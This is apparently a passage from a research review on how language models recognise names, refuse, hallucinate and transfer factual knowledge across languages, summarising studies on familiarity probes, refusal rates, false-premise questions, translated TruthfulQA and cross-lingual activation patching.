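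The CLIKE results are also hard to explain by variation alone. A majority vote over thirteen attempts in the question's language did no better than one attempt with reasoning in that language, while going through another language added eight points. Llama 3's token probabilities, described earlier, stayed almost constant across languages on open questions while its accuracy fell. If a weaker language only flattened the probabilities, the model's confidence should have fallen too. Llama 3 is much smaller than the models Piratla and colleagues tested, so larger models may behave differently.

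Variation in the answers describes the gap more than it explains it, and Piratla and colleagues say its cause remains unclear. The mechanistic studies that *PolyFact* (2026) reviews suggest that a model may have the fact but fail to connect the prompt to it, or fail to put the answer into the right language.

### The name in the question

Piratla and colleagues kept the ECLeKTic questions in the target language but wrote the names as they appear in the source language. This change alone recovered 60 to 70 percent of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models had lost. Most of the difficulty was therefore in recognizing who or what the question was about. This agrees with what Gaber and colleagues found about separate tokens.

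Brzezinka's switch between Polish and English questions also kept the names the same. Bielik's familiarity signal persisted across the switch, and the popularity results suggest that much of the signal's detail comes from Polish training. A familiarity signal can thus be robust to the language of a question while still depending on the language of training. Factual knowledge is less robust, since models recall only some facts outside the language in which they learned them, even when they recognize the name well enough to answer confidently.

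No study has measured both in the same model, though the public Persian models would allow it. One was trained on Persian text that included the subjects' names but not the tested facts, and another was trained on no Persian sentences about those subjects. If a familiarity probe scored the names high in the first model and low in the second, it would be responding to the name alone, whether or not the model could state anything true about the subject.

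## Whether answers and refusals follow the internal signal

Users see a model's answers and refusals, not its activations. A familiarity signal that works equally well in Polish and English helps them only if it affects the model's output, for instance by triggering a refusal to describe someone who does not appear in its training data.

### Refusals in Polish

The four Bielik models almost never decline to answer. Brzezinka collected 2,520 responses in Polish about athletes, five per name from each model, and found two refusals and one hedged answer, although probes separated the famous athletes from the invented ones almost perfectly. Both refusals came from the 11-billion-parameter model, one about an obscure athlete and one about an invented one.

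The prompt's instruction to answer in one sentence may discourage refusals, but it doesn't prevent them. With the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B refused all five times for 7 of the 42 famous athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 24 of the 42 invented ones. The smaller Gemma-4 model didn't refuse all five times for any athlete. Bielik's lack of refusals therefore probably comes more from its training than from the prompt.

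Brzezinka later tested the largest model of each family on 240 real and 80 invented names, again with five answers per name.

| Model | Refusals, real names | Refusals, invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 |

Gemma's refusals depend heavily on what the question is about. It refused 64 percent of the time for real writers, 58 percent for athletes and 52 percent for musicians, but only 3 percent for cities. Familiarity can't easily explain this, because Gemma's activations separated well-known from invented names about as well for writers as for cities. Brzezinka attributes the difference to caution about biographies. A place may also be easier to describe safely, since "a village in Poland" is true of many names on the list.

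These refusals were all measured in Polish, so they can't show whether Gemma refuses equally often in other languages. Refusal rates could differ even if the internal signal were identical. Suppose a model refuses whenever a name's familiarity score is below some threshold, and the scores of obscure names follow the same normal curve in Polish and English. If the threshold is at the average in Polish, the model refuses half of these names. If it is one standard deviation lower in English, the model refuses only 16 percent, although a probe would have the same AUROC in both languages.

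Counting refusals by matching phrases also depends on the language. In the Bielik study, Brzezinka first searched the answers for six Polish text fragments to find refusals. The search matched only a song title and missed both real refusals. A better list in the later study agreed with a language-model judge on 99 percent of answers, but it also contains only Polish phrases. An English list that missed more refusals would make a model look less cautious in English.

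### Changing refusals through the familiarity signal

In Gemma-4-12B, the familiarity signal can control refusals, at least when someone changes it artificially. Brzezinka computed the direction $d$ from the average hidden state of obscure and invented athletes to that of well-known ones at layer 30. While the model generated its answers, a multiple of this direction was added to the hidden state $h$ at every position:

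$$h' = h + \alpha \cdot \text{rms}(h) \cdot d$$

Here $d$ has length 1, $\text{rms}(h)$ is the root mean square of the entries of $h$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. With $\alpha = -24$, which makes names look unfamiliar, refusals for well-known athletes rose from 24 to 100 percent. With $\alpha = 8$, refusals for obscure and invented athletes fell from 73 percent to zero, and the model made up biographies instead. Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal and often produced garbled text.

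The experiment does not show that Gemma normally decides whether to refuse in this way, because the push affects every token of the answer and Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes used to compute it. Without the push, a statistic of the activations ranked refused names as less familiar than answered ones, with an AUROC of 0.955 among well-known athletes, although Gemma refused only seven of them. Among obscure and invented athletes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Later layers predicted refusal much better for this second group, so something besides familiarity seems to influence the decision.

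A similar experiment could test whether the link between familiarity and refusal carries over to another language. Researchers would compute $d$ from Polish prompts and apply it while the model answers English questions about new names. If refusals rose and fell as they do in Polish, the two languages would share a signal that affects refusals, not just one that a probe can read.

### Familiarity and wrong answers

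These models recognize a name much more easily than they describe the person correctly. The familiarity signal is already close to its maximum in the smallest Bielik model (1.5 billion parameters), but under the strict judge that model describes none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five answers. The three larger models, in order of size up to 11 billion parameters, do so for 2, 10 and 19 athletes.

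A familiarity score is therefore a poor estimate of whether an answer is right. A probe may give a village a 95 percent chance of being real even when the model can't answer any questions about it correctly. Brzezinka reduced the probe's ECE from 0.41–0.64 to 0.00–0.06 by fitting Platt scaling to the actual errors, but always predicting the model's overall error rate would do at least as well.

The next table shows how well the probe ranks errors, with semantic entropy for comparison. The last column gives the error rate if the model answers only about the most familiar names, averaged over every possible cutoff. If the ranking were useless, this would be close to the overall error rate.

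| Model | Overall error rate | Probe AUROC for errors | Semantic entropy AUROC | Average error rate with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The probe is useful for Bielik, though most of the remaining answers are still wrong. Its high AUROC for Qwen3 is uncertain because that model got only 7 of 240 names mostly right.

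Counting many refusals as correct makes the probe appear to do worse than chance for Gemma. Gemma refuses mostly when names are unfamiliar, so low familiarity appears to go with correct answers. Without the refusals, only 13 of the 149 remaining names have mostly correct answers, too few to measure how well the probe predicts errors. The distortion also depends on the judge. In a sample that GPT-5.2 re-marked, it counted 20 percent of Gemma's answers as correct, while the original judge, Claude Opus 4.8, counted 37 percent.

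The probe may predict errors mainly because models know more about famous people. Bielik-11B's share of correct answers rises from 6 percent for the least popular tenth of the names to 68 percent for the most popular tenth. Brzezinka found that the probe still helped predict errors in Bielik and Qwen3 after accounting for page views and the kind of entity. Brzezinka also reports that the probe is better than page views alone for choosing which questions Bielik should answer. However, the average error rates given for the two methods are 0.662 and 0.606, and if the probe's is listed first, the probe did worse. It is therefore unclear how much the probe adds to popularity in predicting errors.

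### False premises in eight languages

Xiao and colleagues compared how models respond across languages to questions that assume something false. They asked each question with and without a hint that its premise might be wrong. The table gives the percentage of these questions that two Qwen2.5 models handled correctly.

| Language | 7B, no hint | 7B, hint | 72B, no hint | 72B, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
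| English | 30.6 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| Chinese | 36.1 | 45.6 | 60.5 | 70.8 |
| Vietnamese | 19.7 | 44.2 | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| Indonesian | 22.5 | 38.1 | 59.2 | 72.8 |
| Malay | 19.1 | 37.4 | 55.8 | 73.5 |
| Thai | 19.7 | 32.7 | 55.1 | 67.4 |
| Khmer | 8.2 | 11.6 | 33.3 | 44.9 |
| Lao | 0.7 | 2.0 | 31.3 | 38.1 |

Without a hint, the smaller model correctly answered almost a third of the questions in English but less than one percent in Lao. If there were 147 questions, as the percentages suggest, it got one right in Lao. The larger model did about equally well in six of the languages but much worse in Khmer and Lao.

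Because probes detect false premises and the hints improve the answers, Xiao and colleagues suggest that models underuse information they already have. The Vietnamese results fit this explanation well. Of the questions that the 7B model failed without a hint, the hint recovered a net 31 percent in Vietnamese and 16 percent in English. But it recovered only 4 percent in Khmer and 1 percent in Lao, where the model most needed help. In those two languages, the 7B model may not understand the question well enough, or may be unable to write a good answer.

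The hint may also make a model more likely to reject any premise, true or false. The comparison includes only false-premise questions, so a model that rejected every premise would score very well. Testing the same hint on true-premise questions would show how often it causes wrong rejections.

### Truthfulness in five languages

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 English questions designed to tempt models into repeating common misconceptions. For *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) had it professionally translated into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. They tested six base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. A fine-tuned language model judged whether the answers were truthful. In a separate multiple-choice test, they measured how much probability each model gave to the true options.

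| Average score (%) | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction models, judged truthful | 76.5 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |
| Instruction models, multiple choice | 57.7 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 51.7 |
| Base models, judged truthful | 46.3 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 42.1 |
| Base models, judged informative | 94.0 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 93.5 |

Calvo Figueras and colleagues conclude that the gaps between languages are smaller than expected. Averaged over all twelve models, the judged scores are between 60 and 62 percent in every language except Basque, where they are 49 percent. But these averages combine opposite patterns. The instruction models become steadily less truthful from English to Galician, while the base models appear less truthful in English than in Spanish, Catalan or Galician.

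The base models' pattern comes largely from answers such as "I have no comment", which TruthfulQA counts as truthful. If all the uninformative answers count as truthful, subtracting them leaves 40 percent in English, 33 in Spanish, 35 in Catalan and 36 in both Galician and Basque. English then scores highest again. Gemma's refusals raised its score in a similar way.

These uninformative answers are also direct evidence that abstention can vary by language on the same questions. In a human check of 100 questions, the base version of Llama 3 70B gave uninformative answers 2 percent of the time in English, 33 percent in Spanish and 9 percent in Basque. The prompt may be partly responsible, because one of its six worked examples answers a nonsensical question with "I have no comment", and the base models may have copied this more readily in some languages than in others. The instruction models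 seldom gave uninformative answers, so the result may not apply to the assistants people normally use.

Instruction models can express different amounts of doubt in different languages. Asked in English who wrote "You cannot find peace by avoiding life," one model answered that people often attribute the line to Virginia Woolf but that there is no definitive proof. In Spanish it named Woolf without qualification, and in Basque it named the psychologist Abraham Maslow.

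The size of the gap depends on the model and the method. From English to Basque, the judged score fell by 11 points for the instruction version of Gemma 2 27B and by 30 for Llama 3.1 8B. The multiple-choice test showed almost no difference between English and the three Romance languages, but its scores agreed less with human ratings than the judge's did, so the judged gaps are more credible. However, the judge agreed less with humans in Basque (a kappa of 0.60) than in the other languages (0.70 to 0.75).

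Calvo Figueras and colleagues also repeated the test with machine translations. Within a single language, the overall scores barely changed, but on average about 100 of the 817 answers (roughly one in eight) got a different correctness label, often because a synonym had changed the model's response.

### Consistent answers and shared processing

A model can score similarly in two languages while answering individual questions differently. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) therefore compares answers across languages, question by question, in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models. It uses translated multiple-choice tests of reading (Belebele), academic knowledge (mMMLU) and common sense (mHellaSwag).

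They measured two kinds of agreement. Let $F_a$ be the set of questions a model answers correctly in language $a$. Positive transfer from $a$ to $b$ is the share of these that it also answers correctly in $b$:

$$\text{tr}^{+}(a,b) = \frac{|F_a \cap F_b|}{|F_a|}$$

Negative transfer is the share of wrong answers in $a$ for which the model chooses the same wrong option in $b$. The table gives averages over all language pairs for Qwen2.5 3B. The last column shows the expected negative transfer if answers in different languages were unrelated and all three wrong options were equally likely.

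| Test | Accuracy (%) | Positive transfer (%) | Negative transfer (%) | Negative transfer if unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 51.7 | 59.9 | 27.8 | 16 |
| mMMLU | 47.8 | 66.2 | 44.0 | 17 |
| mHellaSwag | 52.9 | 66.3 | 38.5 | 16 |

If answers were unrelated across languages, positive transfer would equal average accuracy. On Belebele, positive transfer is only eight points higher than that, and part of the difference must come from questions that are easy in every language. Models also repeat errors across languages more often than they would if their answers were unrelated, but this has several possible causes. A model may have the same false information in both languages, or it may tend to choose option A regardless of the question.

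To study how the models produced these answers, Lim and colleagues applied each model's output matrix to earlier layers, as Zhou and colleagues did for calibration. At each layer, they compared the probability of the answer options in the prompt's language with that of their English translations. The middle layers of the smaller Gemma models and of Qwen2.5 3B favored English, while the larger models favored the prompt's language more. On most of the tests, accuracy was lower and transfer was less positive in languages where a model favored English less. Scarce training data in a language could cause both, so the correlation doesn't show that language-specific processing causes errors.

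Lim and colleagues provide better evidence with an intervention. They computed the average difference between English hidden states and those of another language, using 50 parallel questions per test, then added a multiple of it at the last token of new prompts in that language. Xiao and colleagues used a similar mean shift to improve probe transfer, but Lim and colleagues' shift changes the model's own computation and can therefore change its answer.

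Shifting Gemma 2 2B toward English made its answers more accurate and more consistent with its English answers. Shifting it the other way had the opposite effect. The shift is an average difference between languages and contains no information about the answer to a new question, so the improvement suggests that part of the small model's difficulty comes from a general offset between languages. Larger models gained less, and the shift sometimes made Qwen2.5 32B's answers more consistent with English but less accurate.

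Large models can process languages more separately and still contain a signal that a probe can read across languages, which is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' finding that their probes transferred even in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A probe needs only one direction that works in several languages, and the rest of the hidden state can differ greatly between them.

### Inserting activations from English

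*Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a particular English hidden state can correct a wrong answer in another language. It studies questions that a model answers correctly in English but not in translation. On Belebele, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gets 80 percent right in English, 72 percent in French and 55 percent in Hindi and Thai.

The study first measured how closely the model's hidden states for each question matched across languages. For a question with several possible endings, it joined the text to each ending in both languages. A question counted as aligned if each combination was more similar to its own translation than to a translation with a different ending. Questions that the model answered correctly in both languages were aligned more often than those it got right only in English.

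For the main experiment, they used Llama 3.1 8B and a method called activation patching:

1. Run the English question through the model and save the hidden state of the last or second-to-last token at a chosen layer.
2. Run the translated question, which the model normally gets wrong.
3. Replace the hidden state at the corresponding token and layer with the saved English one, and let the remaining layers finish the computation.
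4. Check whether the correct answer letter now has the highest score.

To check whether the English state simply supplied the answer letter, Ravisankar and colleagues repeated the test with a hidden state from an unrelated English question that had the same correct letter. The state from the matching question corrected more errors, and the advantage was concentrated in certain middle layers. The inserted state must therefore carry information specific to the question.

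The English run could still be supplying the answer rather than a better understanding of the question. Its middle layers may already encode the content of the correct option, so the later layers may only need to find the matching letter. The unrelated question doesn't control for this, because its correct option has different content. The result still shows that the later layers can produce the right answer while processing a French or Hindi question, so many of these errors must arise earlier.

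Success on these tests also differs from recognizing a familiar name. Belebele supplies the passage that contains the answer, and the other two tests require common sense and an understanding of short stories. None of them tests whether a model recalls a fact about a person or declines to answer when it can't. The experiment also leaves out questions that the model gets wrong in English but right in another language, so it can't show how many correct answers an English hidden state would make wrong.
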